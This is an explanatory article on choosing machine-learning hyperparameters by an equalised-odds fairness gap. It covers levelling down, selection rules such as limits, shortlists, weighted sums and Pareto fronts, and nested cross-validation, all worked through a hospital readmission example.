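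Corbett-Davies and Goel also disputed the claim that the criterion encourages better prediction. The chance that the scores ranked a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender was similar for Black defendants (0.76) and white defendants (0.75), yet the FPR was much higher for Black defendants. They could equalise the FPRs by making the Black defendants' scores less informative, until that chance fell to 0.57, barely better than guessing. This example concerns only the FPR, and an equalised-odds gap would also include the effect on the TPR.

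Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, found that the best possible model will not generally have equal error rates across groups, even when the data represent the population well. The one exception among the situations they studied is when patients with the same outcome have the same distribution of characteristics in every group and the model doesn't use group membership.

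Still, a returning patient in group B is twice as likely to be missed as one in group A, whatever the cause. The hospital may also be able to change the cause. For example, better information about who lives alone or can't afford medicine might identify some of the 16 returning patients at the low-risk level. So the gap is worth reporting as a reason to investigate. Hardt and colleagues wrote that checking for equalised odds cannot prove a model fair or unfair. Pfohl and colleagues recommend adding comparisons that adjust for differences between the groups' characteristics.

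The gap is harder to defend as a target here. Without better information, the hospital can narrow it only by treating patients differently even though they have the same risk, or by making the labels less informative for everyone.

### Smaller gaps through worse service

Suppose the hospital randomly removes 80 of the 320 high-risk patients in group A from its list. Group A's TPR falls to 0.60, the same as group B's, and its FPR falls to 0.17, so the equalised-odds gap drops from 0.20 to 0.07. About 48 of the 80 patients will return to hospital without having received the extra care, and nobody in group B is better off.

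Philosophers call this *levelling down*. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) explain why fairness methods often produce it. Changing a classifier's least certain labels reduces accuracy the least, so a method that optimises for both equality and accuracy changes uncertain cases in both groups, raising the TPR in one and lowering it in the other. When they ran Fairlearn's introductory example with three fairness constraints, each improved the relevant rate for one group and worsened it for the other.

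A smaller gap sometimes comes with lower accuracy for every group. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers with increasingly strong penalties on the TPR gap. The gap shrank, but accuracy fell even for the worst-served group. They traced the problem to large neural networks that fit their training data almost perfectly. Such a network has almost no gap on the training data, so a penalty applied there cannot correct the errors it will make on new images.

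This outcome is avoidable. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, compared fairness methods on seven image datasets to see whether they could reduce disparities without making any group worse off than under an ordinary model. Many methods did not reliably beat a well-tuned ordinary model, but a combination of data augmentation techniques, which train the model on altered images, consistently reduced disparities without sacrificing performance.

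A developer can also change the objective. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum acceptable rate for every group, and *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests combining equality with a baseline that protects each group from levelling down. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) compares two ways of rewarding fairness in decisions such as lending. Giving more weight to equality can reduce the advantaged group's acceptance rate, whereas giving more weight to a "Rawlsian" objective, which focuses on the worst-off group, never lowers any group's rate.

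Mittelstadt and colleagues accept the gap as a warning sign and object mainly to using it to choose models. But reporting the gap alone can also hide harm. A fall from 0.20 to 0.07 looks like an improvement even when group A's TPR fell by 20 percentage points and group B's did not change.

### A classifier that flags no one

The hospital could get a gap of zero by labelling every patient negative, because the TPR and FPR would then be 0 in both groups. Labelling everyone positive would also work, as would assigning positive labels at random with the same probability in each group.

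Accuracy gives only weak protection against this. Since 720 of the 1,000 patients do not return, a classifier that flags no one is 72% accurate, compared with 79.6% for model P. Zietlow and colleagues recommend reporting the accuracy of the worst-served group, which is 70% for the classifier that flags no one and 78% for model P. They prefer this measure to the lowest group TPR because a classifier that flags everyone has a perfect TPR in every group.

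A nearly useless classifier can also have a small gap. The difference between two rates can't exceed the larger rate, so the gap is small when a classifier flags hardly anyone. A classifier that caught 6% of returning patients in group A and 2% in group B, with FPRs close to zero, would have a gap of 0.04. That is less than half of model P's gap, although the classifier is three times as likely to catch a returning patient in group A as in group B.

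A reader who sees the TPRs will reject such a classifier at once, but an automatic search may select it, and ordinary hyperparameter values can produce it. For example, a very strong penalty on complexity can push every patient's score towards the overall readmission rate of 28%. With the default threshold of 50%, the model then labels everyone negative. This gives a gap of zero, so a search for the smallest gap will select the model unless the selection rule excludes useless classifiers.

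## Why choose hyperparameters by the gap, and by what rule?

Configurations with almost the same accuracy can have very different gaps, so a developer who looks only at accuracy may miss a much fairer one. This is the main reason for including the gap in a hyperparameter search. The search also needs a rule for weighing the gap against accuracy, because minimising the gap alone could select a classifier that flags no one.

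### Similar accuracy, different gaps

In *A Bandit-Based Algorithm for Fairness-Aware Hyperparameter Optimization* (2020), Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues trained thousands of models on Adult, a standard dataset for predicting from census records whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. One model was 0.8% less accurate than the most accurate one but scored 44.8% higher on fairness. In *Fair Bayesian Optimization* (2020), Perrone, Donini and colleagues found a similar trade-off among random forests that predicted reoffending. Reducing accuracy from 0.69 to 0.67 lowered unfairness from 0.13 to 0.04.

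Using the hyperparameter search to reduce the gap is also convenient, because developers usually run a search anyway and can compute the gap from the same predictions they use to measure accuracy. The approach works with any type of model. It requires each person's group in the validation data but not when the finished model makes a prediction, whereas setting a different threshold for each group requires the group for every prediction.

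The most detailed early evidence comes from *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization* (Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues, 2021), a study of more than 500,000 applications to open a bank account, about 1% of them fraudulent. The bank wanted to catch as many frauds as possible while keeping the FPR below 5%, because a false positive denies an account to a legitimate customer. The researchers measured fairness by dividing the lowest FPR of any age group by the highest, so a value of 1 meant equal rates.

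Their search covered five model types, the hyperparameters of each, and three ways of thinning out the legitimate applications in the training data. They gave every search method the same training budget, ran each one 15 times and tested the chosen models on separate data. The methods included random search and Hyperband, which tries many configurations on a little training data and gives more data only to the most promising. Each method had a version that considered only fraud detection and a version that also rewarded fairness.

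| Search method | Frauds caught | Lowest FPR / highest FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 68.1% | 0.45 |
| Hyperband | 68.4% | 0.35 |
| Random search with fairness, equal weights | 62.6% | 0.69 |
| Hyperband with fairness, equal weights | 52.6% | 0.81 |
| Hyperband with fairness, automatic weights | 64.0% | 0.74 |

The highest FPR of any age group was nearly three times the lowest with ordinary Hyperband, and about a third higher than the lowest with automatic weights. In relative terms, fairness rose by 111% and fraud detection fell by 6%. Cruz and colleagues estimated that the bank would approve 411 more accounts a month for legitimate older applicants.

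These results are good evidence that a search can find fairer models, but they concern only the FPR. The chosen models could have caught very different shares of the frauds in each age group, which would produce a large equalised-odds gap. The table also shows how much the loss in detected fraud depends on the rule. With equal weights, Hyperband gained a little more fairness but caught only 52.6% of the frauds.

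### Which settings matter

Perrone and colleagues studied which hyperparameters affect fairness most. For each combination of algorithm and dataset, they trained 1,000 models with random settings and estimated how much of the variation in unfairness came from each hyperparameter. The most influential ones usually controlled regularisation, which keeps a model simple. For random forests, the most influential was often the maximum depth of the trees.

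They explained this with a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose one feature records a person's group and is unrelated to the others. Changing the group then shifts the person's score by exactly that feature's weight, so the label can change only for people whose scores are close to the threshold. Regularisation shrinks this weight, so fewer people's labels can change. However, it also shrinks the weights of useful features, so too much of it can produce a classifier that flags no one.

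In the 2026 image benchmark, Tan and colleagues compared four optimisers (the procedures that adjust a network's parameters during training), six batch sizes (the number of images processed between adjustments) and four network sizes. They measured how much the average results varied with each choice, using five measures of performance and fairness on each of seven datasets. The optimiser produced the largest variation in 23 of the 35 comparisons, including five of the seven for equalised odds.

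The differences between optimisers were sometimes large enough to matter. On one set of skin images, switching from SGD to Adam reduced the mean absolute gap from 0.12 to 0.07, but it also reduced the area under the curve, a measure of how well scores separate the classes, from 0.88 to 0.86. Across repeated runs with the same optimiser, the gap had a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.03, so some of the apparent improvement may be chance.

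Network size usually mattered less. The one clear exception was Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs grouped by land or water background. There, moving from an 18-layer to a 101-layer network reduced the mean absolute gap from 0.33 to 0.19 and raised accuracy from 86% to 90%. Starting from a network already trained on a large, general image collection often improved performance but did not consistently narrow the differences between groups.

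Tan and colleagues recommend focusing tuning on the optimiser, its learning rate and the choice of pretrained network. Weight decay, a common form of regularisation, made little difference on most of their datasets. *Fair Bayesian Optimization* puts more emphasis on regularisation, but it also found the initial learning rate to be the most influential setting for neural networks. The settings worth searching therefore depend on the type of model, and one that matters for a random forest may not exist in an image network.

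The benchmark also covered large vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. The researchers used these models without further training, so the choice was between ready-made models. Switching to a different family of models usually improved fairness more than choosing a larger model from the same family. Different measures of fairness sometimes gave conflicting results. In the LLaVA 1.6 family, increasing the size from 7 billion to 34 billion parameters halved the mean absolute gap, from 0.12 to 0.06, averaged over datasets, but almost doubled the difference in accuracy between groups, from 3.9 to 7.3 percentage points.

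### Fairness methods need tuning too

Many methods for reducing unfairness add a penalty or constraint to training, and the developer has to set its strength. For example, Tan and colleagues varied the strength of one penalty on group differences from 0.01 to 5, and allowed 100 to 200 trials for each combination of method and dataset.

Choosing the penalty's strength by accuracy alone tends to select a penalty with little effect, because a stronger one often reduces accuracy. Perrone and colleagues instead tuned two fairness methods for accuracy subject to a limit on unfairness. Their search found more accurate models within the limit, usually in fewer trials than random search or an ordinary search for accuracy.

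Ordinary models are worth keeping in the same search. Cruz and colleagues added a specialised fairness method to theirs, but the automatically weighted Hyperband selected only ordinary LightGBM models. Only one model from the specialised method was among the best available trade-offs between fairness and fraud detection.

### Four configurations and four choices

Suppose the hospital's search produces four configurations, K, L, M and N. For now, we treat their scores as exact, although in practice they would be estimates with sampling noise. Configuration N labels every patient negative.

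| Configuration | Accuracy | Equalised-odds gap | Rule that chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0.84 | 0.16 | highest accuracy |
| L | 0.83 | 0.09 | highest accuracy with a gap of at most 0.10 |
| M | 0.81 | 0.05 | smallest gap among configurations with at least 95% of the best accuracy |
| N | 0.72 | 0.00 | smallest gap |

Choosing by the gap alone gives N, which is of no use to the hospital. Choosing by accuracy alone gives K, even though L is only one percentage point less accurate and has little more than half the gap. L and M are both reasonable choices, and deciding between them depends on whether reducing the gap by a further 0.04 is worth two percentage points of accuracy. Each rule trades the two off differently.

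### A limit on the gap

One way to combine the measures is to set a maximum gap and choose the most accurate configuration within it. The mlr3fairness measure with a limit of 0.05 works this way. If the hospital has only four candidates, it can cross out those that exceed the limit. With thousands of configurations, discarding them this way would waste much of the search on models that exceed the limit.

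Perrone and colleagues designed their method for this situation. It adapts Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to decide what to try next:

1. Train a few configurations, such as a random selection, and record the accuracy and unfairness of each.
2. Use these results to predict the accuracy and unfairness of untried configurations, along with the uncertainty of each prediction.
3. For each untried configuration, multiply the expected improvement in accuracy by the probability of staying within the limit, and train the configuration with the highest product.
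4. Update the predictions and repeat until the budget runs out, then return the most accurate configuration within the limit.

Step 3 uses only the probability of meeting the limit until the search finds a configuration that meets it. The method can apply several limits at once. For equalised odds, the researchers required both the TPR gap and the FPR gap to be at most 0.05, which is the same as limiting the larger gap to 0.05.

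In most of their experiments, the limit applied to demographic parity. On Adult, their method found a good model within the limit five times faster than random search. In one example run, ordinary Bayesian optimisation for accuracy never found a model within the limit. Random search found one, but it was no more accurate than always predicting the majority class, which is right about 76% of the time. These results come from the same validation data that guided the search, so they are probably optimistic.

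If the hospital lowered its limit on the gap from 0.10 to 0.04, only N would qualify, and the rule would choose a classifier that flags no one. This is the same problem that occurred with random search. A limit on the gap therefore needs to be combined with a minimum standard of usefulness, such as a lowest acceptable TPR in each group.

### A shortlist of accurate models

The opposite approach is to protect accuracy first. Donini, Oneto and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints*, used ten-fold cross-validation to find the highest accuracy of any configuration. They then shortlisted the configurations with more than 90% of that accuracy and chose the one with the smallest equal-opportunity gap.

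For the hospital, 90% of the best accuracy is 0.756, so the rule shortlists K, L and M and selects M. With a tolerance of 95%, the cut-off is 0.798 and the rule still selects M. With 85%, the cut-off is 0.714, so N also qualifies, and the rule selects it because its gap is zero. The rule is safe only if the cut-off is well above the accuracy of a useless classifier.

When one outcome is rare, a shortlist based on accuracy can include useless classifiers. In the bank data, a classifier that flagged nobody would be about 99% accurate, so it would make any reasonable shortlist and have the smallest possible gap. This could happen even on Adult, where the best support vector machine that Donini and colleagues tested was 84% accurate. Their cut-off, 90% of that, is just below the 76% accuracy that comes from always predicting the majority class. The cut-off would therefore have admitted a model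 that did so, although the model their rule chose was 82% accurate. A shortlist based on balanced accuracy would be safer, because a classifier that gives everyone the same label always scores 0.5.

The researchers included the rule as a check on their main method, which adds a fairness constraint to training. They wanted to know whether a simple change in how they selected hyperparameters would do just as well. They compared three approaches on five datasets, using support vector machines that could draw curved boundaries between the classes and had the sensitive attribute as an input:

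| Dataset | TPR gap, chosen by accuracy | TPR gap, chosen from shortlist | TPR gap, constraint in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| COMPAS | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Adult | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| German | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Drug | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.07 |

The shortlist reduced the gap on every dataset and lowered accuracy by at most three percentage points, but the training constraint reduced the gap much further with a similar loss of accuracy. This result is less encouraging for selection than the one from bank fraud. One likely reason is that Donini and colleagues searched only two settings of a single type of model, whereas the fraud study searched five types and different ways of preparing the data. The wider search would have been more likely to produce a fair model for the rule to choose.

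The comparison was also biased against the shortlist, because the researchers kept only datasets on which the shortlisted model still had a gap above 0.1. This rule excluded several common datasets. The table therefore does not show how often better selection would be enough on its own.

### A weighted sum

A third possibility is to combine accuracy and fairness in one score:

score = α × accuracy + (1 − α) × (1 − gap)

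The weight α is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses the importance of accuracy. With α = 0.5, a point of accuracy is worth the same as a point of gap. The scores for K, L, M and N are then 0.84, 0.87, 0.88 and 0.86, so M wins. Other weights give other answers:

- below 0.36, the best score belongs to N
- from 0.36 to 0.67, it belongs to M
- from 0.67 to 0.875, it belongs to L
- above 0.875, it belongs to K

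A weight is easy to justify if the values of accuracy and a smaller gap are both known. Cruz and colleagues give the example of an organisation that would pay a fixed amount to avoid each false positive in a disadvantaged group. Without such a value, even equal weights are a judgement about how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap. That amount also changes if the developer replaces the gap with a ratio or reports accuracy on another scale.

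The automatic version of Hyperband tries to avoid choosing a weight by hand. It takes the average fairness and average performance of the configurations in the search and sets

α = 0.5 × (average fairness − average performance) + 0.5

If the models tried so far are fairer than they are accurate, the search gives more weight to accuracy, and vice versa. The hospital's four configurations have an average fairness (1 minus the gap) of 0.925 and an average accuracy of 0.80, so accuracy gets a weight of 0.56 and the search again selects M. The developer no longer has to choose the weight, but the formula doesn't account for the harm done by a missed patient or a false alarm. Adding a few poor configurations to the search would also change the weight, even if the good ones stayed the same.

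A weighted sum can also miss good compromises. Suppose a fifth configuration had an accuracy of 0.815 and a gap of 0.07. It would be more accurate than M and have a smaller gap than L, but at every weight either L or M would score higher. Cruz and colleagues accepted this risk because the trade-offs in their data mostly formed a curve without the dips where such compromises lie.

### The Pareto front

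A developer can also postpone the choice and keep every configuration that might be worth using. One configuration *dominates* another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The *Pareto front* is the set of configurations that no other dominates. All four of the hospital's new configurations are on the front. Model P from the earlier sections, with an accuracy of 0.796 and a gap of 0.10, is off the front because L is more accurate and has a smaller gap.

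The front shows how much accuracy is lost with each reduction in the gap. Moving from K to L reduces the gap by 0.07 and lowers accuracy by one point. Moving from L to M reduces the gap by 0.04 and lowers accuracy by two points, and moving from M to N removes the last 0.05 but lowers accuracy by nine points. *FairPilot* (2023), a system for exploring hyperparameters, applies this idea by showing the settings that give the best available trade-offs for each type of model.

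Researchers often compare whole fronts by their *hypervolume*. To calculate it, they choose a reference point that is worse than the results of interest, such as an accuracy of 0.70 and a gap of 0.20. On a graph of accuracy against gap, each configuration covers the rectangle between itself and this point. The hypervolume is the total area the rectangles cover, counting any overlap once. For the hospital it is 0.0201, and it would have been 0.0165 if the search had not found M.

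Hypervolume depends on the reference point. N contributes about 5% of the hospital's hypervolume, but it would contribute 18% if the reference accuracy were 0.50. A search could therefore score higher by finding useless classifiers. Hypervolume also scores a set of configurations rather than each one, so we can use it to compare searches but not to choose a model.

Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, point out that a curve can have a high hypervolume despite poor results in places. They add an inverted hypervolume, measured from the best corner of the graph, for which smaller values are better. On a dataset of face photographs, the method FairBiNN had a higher hypervolume than their own method (0.89 compared with 0.86) but a much worse inverted hypervolume (0.26 compared with 0.10), because it found some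 excellent trade-offs and some bad ones. Their fairness measure was demographic parity, but the same calculation works for the equalised-odds gap.

A front can include more than two measures. Robertson and colleagues developed ManyFairHPO, which searches for good trade-offs between accuracy and several fairness metrics at once. In their tests, its trade-offs between accuracy and each fairness metric were about as good as those from a separate search for each metric. It also showed where reducing one kind of unfairness increased another, which a search for a small equalised-odds gap would not reveal. These conflicts depended on the dataset and model type, and were somewhat stronger among models with lower error.

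Someone still has to choose one model from the front. For ordinary models in the 2026 image benchmark, Tan and colleagues plotted the accuracy for one group against the accuracy for the other and marked an ideal point that combined the highest accuracy for each group. They chose the model closest to that point. For the hospital's accuracy and gap, the ideal point would be an accuracy of 0.84 with a gap of zero, and M would be the closest model.

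They then compared each fairness method with the chosen ordinary model. Among models that were more accurate for both groups, they took the one with the smallest difference in accuracy between the groups. If there were none, they accepted a model that helped the worse-served group at the expense of the other. They took a model that was worse for both groups only as a last resort. This order of preference guards against levelling down, which a rule based only on overall accuracy and the gap can miss.

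### Fixed limits or the whole front?

The main argument for a fixed limit is that people can agree on it before they see any results. A hospital board might decide that a gap above 0.10 is unacceptable, and the developer then cannot relax the standard to admit a favourite model with a gap of 0.12. A limit also focuses the search on models that the hospital could use.

But *Fair and Green Hyperparameter Optimization* (2022) argues for searching for the whole front, because a sensible limit may be hard to name in advance. Cruz and colleagues add that a limit may be impossible to meet, and that a search for a single trade-off leaves people unaware of the alternatives. With a limit of 0.10, the hospital would get L and might never learn that giving up two more points of accuracy would reduce the gap to 0.05. Cruz and colleagues think the people responsible for the model should see all the best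 options and decide, unless there is a clear reason for a particular trade-off.

Requirements can also change after a model is in use. Sakata and Fukuchi imagine a company that trains a large language model to meet current guidelines, then faces stricter ones a few months later, when retraining would be too expensive. If the hospital had kept the whole front and its limit dropped to 0.05, it could switch to M without a new search.

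Every extra measure makes it harder for one configuration to dominate another, so a search with many fairness metrics may leave people with a very long front to choose from. Choosing after seeing the results also lets them favour the model they already wanted. Nested cross-validation repeats the selection in every outer fold, so a committee would have to make the same kind of judgement several times without being influenced by its earlier choices, and a written rule is more practical. The hospital could still use a front from an earlier, separate dataset to choose the rule.

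## How does nested cross-validation choose and test a model by its gap?

Nested cross-validation puts one cross-validation inside another. The inner one chooses a configuration, and the outer one tests that choice on people whose data were not used to make it.

### Why one loop is not enough

If a hospital compares 20 configurations by ordinary cross-validation, reporting the winner's score from that comparison can be misleading. Varma and Simon (2006) showed this in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*. They generated artificial datasets of 40 samples, 20 in each class, with 6,000 features that had no relation to the class, so no classifier could beat guessing and the true error rate was 50%. For each dataset, they tuned one setting of a simple classifier by ten-fold cross-validation and kept the value with the lowest error. That lowest error averaged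 37.8%.

The winning values scored well partly by chance on the samples used to choose them. *Selection optimism* is the amount by which a winner's score looks better than its true value because the search picked it for that score. To remove this optimism, Varma and Simon left out one sample, repeated the whole tuning process on the other 39, and tested the resulting classifier on the omitted sample. They did this for each of the 40 samples, and the nested estimate averaged 54.2%.

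This is slightly too high. Varma and Simon attributed this to the smaller training set, but a larger one would not have helped because the features were meaningless. A more likely reason is that leaving out a sample puts its class in the minority, 19 to 20, which biases the classifier towards the wrong class. Small imbalances between folds can therefore distort a result even when the two loops are properly separate.

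According to *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, nested cross-validation is the procedure that the statistician M. Stone had earlier called "cross-validatory assessment of the cross-validatory choice".

### The procedure

Suppose the hospital uses five outer folds, four inner folds and 20 configurations. It chooses the configuration with the smallest gap among those whose accuracy is at least 95% of the best.

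1. Divide the 1,000 patients into five outer folds of 200.
2. Set one outer fold aside as test data. The other 800 patients form the outer training set.
3. Divide the outer training set into four inner folds of 200.
4. Cross-validate one configuration on the inner folds, training on 600 patients and validating on 200 each time, and combine the four results for accuracy and for the gap.
5. Score the other 19 configurations on the same inner folds.
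6. Apply the selection rule to choose one configuration.
7. Refit the chosen configuration, which means training it again on all 800 patients.
8. Label the 200 patients in the outer fold and compute the gap once. Change nothing in response to the result.
9. Repeat steps 2 to 8 until every outer fold has served as test data, then combine the five results.

Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give a formula for the number of models this requires:

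fits = outer folds × (inner folds × configurations + 1)

For the hospital, that is 5 × (4 × 20 + 1) = 405 fits. Comparing the configurations takes 400, and the refits in step 7 take the other five. Larger searches can require many more fits. In an example from Baygin and colleagues, five hyperparameters with four values each make 1,024 configurations, which require 51,210 fits with ten outer and five inner folds. Trying 100 random configurations instead would take 5,010 fits.

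Another way to save time is to simplify the inner loop. *Exploring the impact of fairness-aware criteria in AutoML* (2026) used five outer folds and split the data inside each one only once, into training and validation sets. The hospital would then need only 105 fits, but if the validation set held 200 patients, every configuration's TPR for group B would depend on about 8 people. Two inner folds of 400 patients would each contain 16 returning patients from group B, but the inner-loop models would train on 400 patients instead of 600.

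### The final model

The nine steps produce five models, possibly with five different configurations, but the hospital uses none of them. To make the final model, it runs the inner search again on all 1,000 patients, chooses a configuration by the same rule, and trains a model with that configuration on all 1,000. With four folds, this takes another 81 fits.

The outer result therefore assesses the selection procedure, not one fixed model. *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* makes the same point about ordinary cross-validation, whose error estimate applies to the method of building a model. *Estimating misclassification error* advises against using cross-validation to estimate the error of a particular trained classifier.

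Suppose the search chooses configuration L in three outer folds and M in two, then chooses M when it runs on all the data. The outer gap comes from a mixture of L and M models, each trained on 800 patients. It is a reasonable estimate of the gap this procedure will produce at this hospital, but the M model now in use could have a larger or smaller gap, which can be measured directly only on new patients.

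Choosing whichever of the five models had the smallest gap on its outer fold would use the test data for selection, so that model's gap would again be an optimistic estimate. Baygin and colleagues suggest reporting how often the search selects each configuration, because this shows how stable the choice is.

The outer folds also come from the same hospital as the training data, so they can't show how well the procedure would work elsewhere. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020), a study of predicting reoffending, used five outer and five inner folds. To see whether its models worked in another region, it also tuned and trained them on data from Broward County and tested them on a complete dataset from Kentucky.

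### What belongs inside the loop

Anything the developer learns from data has to be learned again within each training set. Baygin and colleagues apply this rule to filling in missing values, rescaling and selecting features, rebalancing the classes and setting the decision threshold. To show why it matters, they use an invented dataset of 60 people with random labels and 10,000 meaningless features. The classifier appears 93.3% accurate if the developer selects the most predictive features from the whole dataset before dividing it, but only 51.7% accurate if the features are selected within each training set. Adding an outer loop after selecting the features would not correct the first figure, because the choice of features already reflects the test labels.

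The same applies to corrections for particular groups. Model P catches 28 of group B's 40 returning patients. Suppose the hospital lowers group B's threshold until the model catches 32, which matches group A's TPR of 0.80. The TPR gap on these patients is now zero because the hospital used their outcomes to set the threshold, but the gap might still be substantial on new patients. To test the correction fairly, the hospital must choose both groups' thresholds from the outer training set and apply them unchanged to the outer fold.

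The inner loop must also use different patients for setting the thresholds and measuring the gap. If the developer adjusted the thresholds on each inner fold's validation patients, almost every configuration would seem to have a small TPR gap there, and the search would not show which corrections would hold up on other people. A flexible model's scores on its own training patients are also unrealistically good, so the developer may need to hold back some training data for setting thresholds. This leaves even fewer people from group B for everything else.

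The bank fraud study by Cruz and colleagues used a simpler arrangement, with one validation set and one test set. They used the validation data both to set each model's threshold and to choose among the models, then applied the same threshold to the test data. Both choices could therefore make the validation results too optimistic, but the test data influenced neither choice.

Ez-zizi, Seelam and colleagues (2026), in *A Flexible-Horizon Clinical Decision Support Model for Dementia Early Detection*, used five outer and two inner folds. Because patients had an average of 3.3 visits, the researchers kept each patient's records in the same outer fold. Otherwise a model could have been trained on one visit and tested on another by the same person. They added artificial dementia cases to balance the classes, but only in the training data. They chose hyperparameters by a combination of sensitivity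 and specificity, then used the outer folds to assess fairness.

However, Ez-zizi and colleagues also compared six algorithms on the outer folds and chose the best, so the winner's results on those folds include some selection optimism. This optimism is probably small with six candidates and tens of thousands of patients, but it could matter more for a small group within the data. Letting the inner loop choose the algorithm too would have avoided it.

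### Splitting by label and group

The hospital can divide its patients so that every inner fold and every outer fold has the same composition:

| | Returned | Did not return |
|---|---|---|
| **Group A** | 48 | 112 |
| **Group B** | 8 | 32 |

The procedure combines the label and the group into one variable with four values and stratifies on it, first for the outer folds and again for the inner ones. This makes the folds comparable but doesn't add any patients, so one more miss in group B still lowers that group's TPR on a fold by 12.5 percentage points.

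Stratification matters most for very small groups. Suppose the hospital also wants to monitor a subgroup with only five returning patients in the outer training set. If it ignores the subgroup when making the four inner folds, each of these patients has a three-in-four chance of being outside any given fold. The chance that all five are outside it is about

(3/4)⁵ = 0.24

In that case, the subgroup's TPR on the fold is undefined, because the number of actual positives, its denominator, is zero. The chance that this happens in at least one of the four inner folds is about 76%.

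Stratification would put two of the five patients in one fold and one in each of the others. Every fold would then have a TPR for the subgroup, but in three of them it could only be 0 or 1. With five outer and four inner folds, the whole dataset needs at least five returning patients for the rate to be defined in every fold, so that each outer fold tests one and the other four go to separate inner folds. Five patients are still far too few to judge a model.

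How the software handles an undefined rate can affect the choice of configuration. If it replaces the missing TPR with 0, the TPR gap on that fold equals the highest TPR of any other group. A search for a small gap will then favour configurations that miss more patients in the other groups. If there are only two groups and the software leaves out the one without a rate, it may report a TPR gap of zero even though it has not compared the groups. Baygin and colleagues recommend reporting such results as undefined unless the researchers have specified another convention in advance.

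Better splitting can't help if a group has no positives anywhere in the data. For this reason, *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (2020) left two combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute, both involving race, out of its TPR comparison.

### Fold-averaged and pooled gaps

There are two ways to combine the results from several folds. The *fold-averaged gap* is the mean of the absolute gaps computed on each fold. The *pooled gap* is a single gap computed from the combined held-out predictions of all folds. Forman and Scholz, in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, warn that papers and software packages combine fold results in incompatible ways for other measures too, including accuracy.

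Accuracy differs only if the folds have different sizes. In an example from Baygin and colleagues with folds of 10 and 90 people, the average accuracy of the two folds is 85%, but the pooled accuracy is 81%. A gap can differ even when the folds are perfectly balanced. Suppose model P's results come from five outer folds, and its FPR gap is smaller than its TPR gap on each one:

| Outer fold | Caught in A, of 48 | Caught in B, of 8 | TPR in B minus TPR in A | Gap |
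|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 7 | +0.08 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 39 | 5 | −0.19 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 38 | 4 | −0.29 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 39 | 7 | +0.06 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 38 | 5 | −0.17 | 0.17 |

The fold-averaged gap is 0.16. Pooling the predictions gives TPRs of 192/240 and 28/40, so the pooled gap is 0.10. The results differ because group B has the higher TPR on two folds. When the predictions are pooled, these differences partly offset the others, but every difference increases the fold-averaged gap, whichever group it favours. When all folds have the same composition, the fold-averaged gap is never smaller than the pooled gap.

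This can make a search choose a worse model. Suppose the model missed one more returning patient from group B in fold 1. The pooled gap would rise from 0.10 to 0.125, because group B is already worse off overall. But group B's TPR on fold 1 would fall towards group A's, so the fold-averaged gap would drop from 0.158 to 0.150. A search that minimised the fold-averaged gap would therefore prefer the model that missed the extra patient.

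Pooling the inner folds' predictions for each configuration avoids this problem, and the TPR is then defined as long as the group has at least one positive in the outer training set. On the outer folds, however, pooling can hide differences between models. If the model tested on one fold really favours group A and the model tested on another favours group B, their gaps can cancel in the pooled result. The hospital will use only one model, and its patients will experience that model's full gap.

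Baygin and colleagues prefer pooled predictions for the main result because readers can recalculate every measure from the counts. They recommend using the results from each fold to show how much the answer depends on the split. For a fairness gap, the fold results should keep their signs, as in the fourth column of the table, so that readers can see whether the same group is worse off in every fold.

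### A documented protocol

Robertson and colleagues used nested cross-validation in ManyFairHPO, which searches over several fairness metrics at once. In their appendix, they describe dividing each dataset into training, validation and test folds, stratified by both the label and the sensitive attribute. For each configuration, they trained a model on the training fold and measured its predictive performance and unfairness on the validation fold. They added the results to an archive of all the configurations tried.

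Robertson and colleagues ran each search with ten random seeds for every combination of three model types and five datasets, trying 1,000 configurations per search. They delayed the final choice until people had examined the trade-offs and given each measure a weight. A program could then choose the configuration with the lowest weighted sum, and could repeat this step in every outer fold if the weights stayed fixed.

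The appendix is unusually clear about stratification, but it doesn't give the number of folds or say how their results are combined. Both matter for datasets this small. The smallest, on bank marketing, has 764 people, 23% of them positive and 36% in the smaller age group. If both age groups had the same base rate, the smaller one would contain about 63 positives, or 13 in each of five outer folds. That is close to the hospital's 8, and the search would have 1,000 chances to find a configuration that happened to do well on them.

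### Is the outer loop necessary?

Wainer and Cawley (2018) argue in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications* that developers can often skip the outer loop when they only want to choose a classifier. They compared nested cross-validation with a "flat" version, which uses the same folds to tune each algorithm and to compare the tuned algorithms. The flat scores are optimistic, but if they are about equally optimistic for every algorithm, the best one still ranks first.

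They tested this with 12 algorithms on 115 datasets. Six times for each dataset, they used each method to choose an algorithm on one half of the data, then measured the chosen algorithm's accuracy on the other half. The two methods agreed 71% of the time when choosing between the three strongest algorithms. When choosing between all 12, the methods agreed 62% of the time, compared with 8% by chance. On average, the difference in accuracy between the two choices was smaller than the ordinary error in estimating accuracy.

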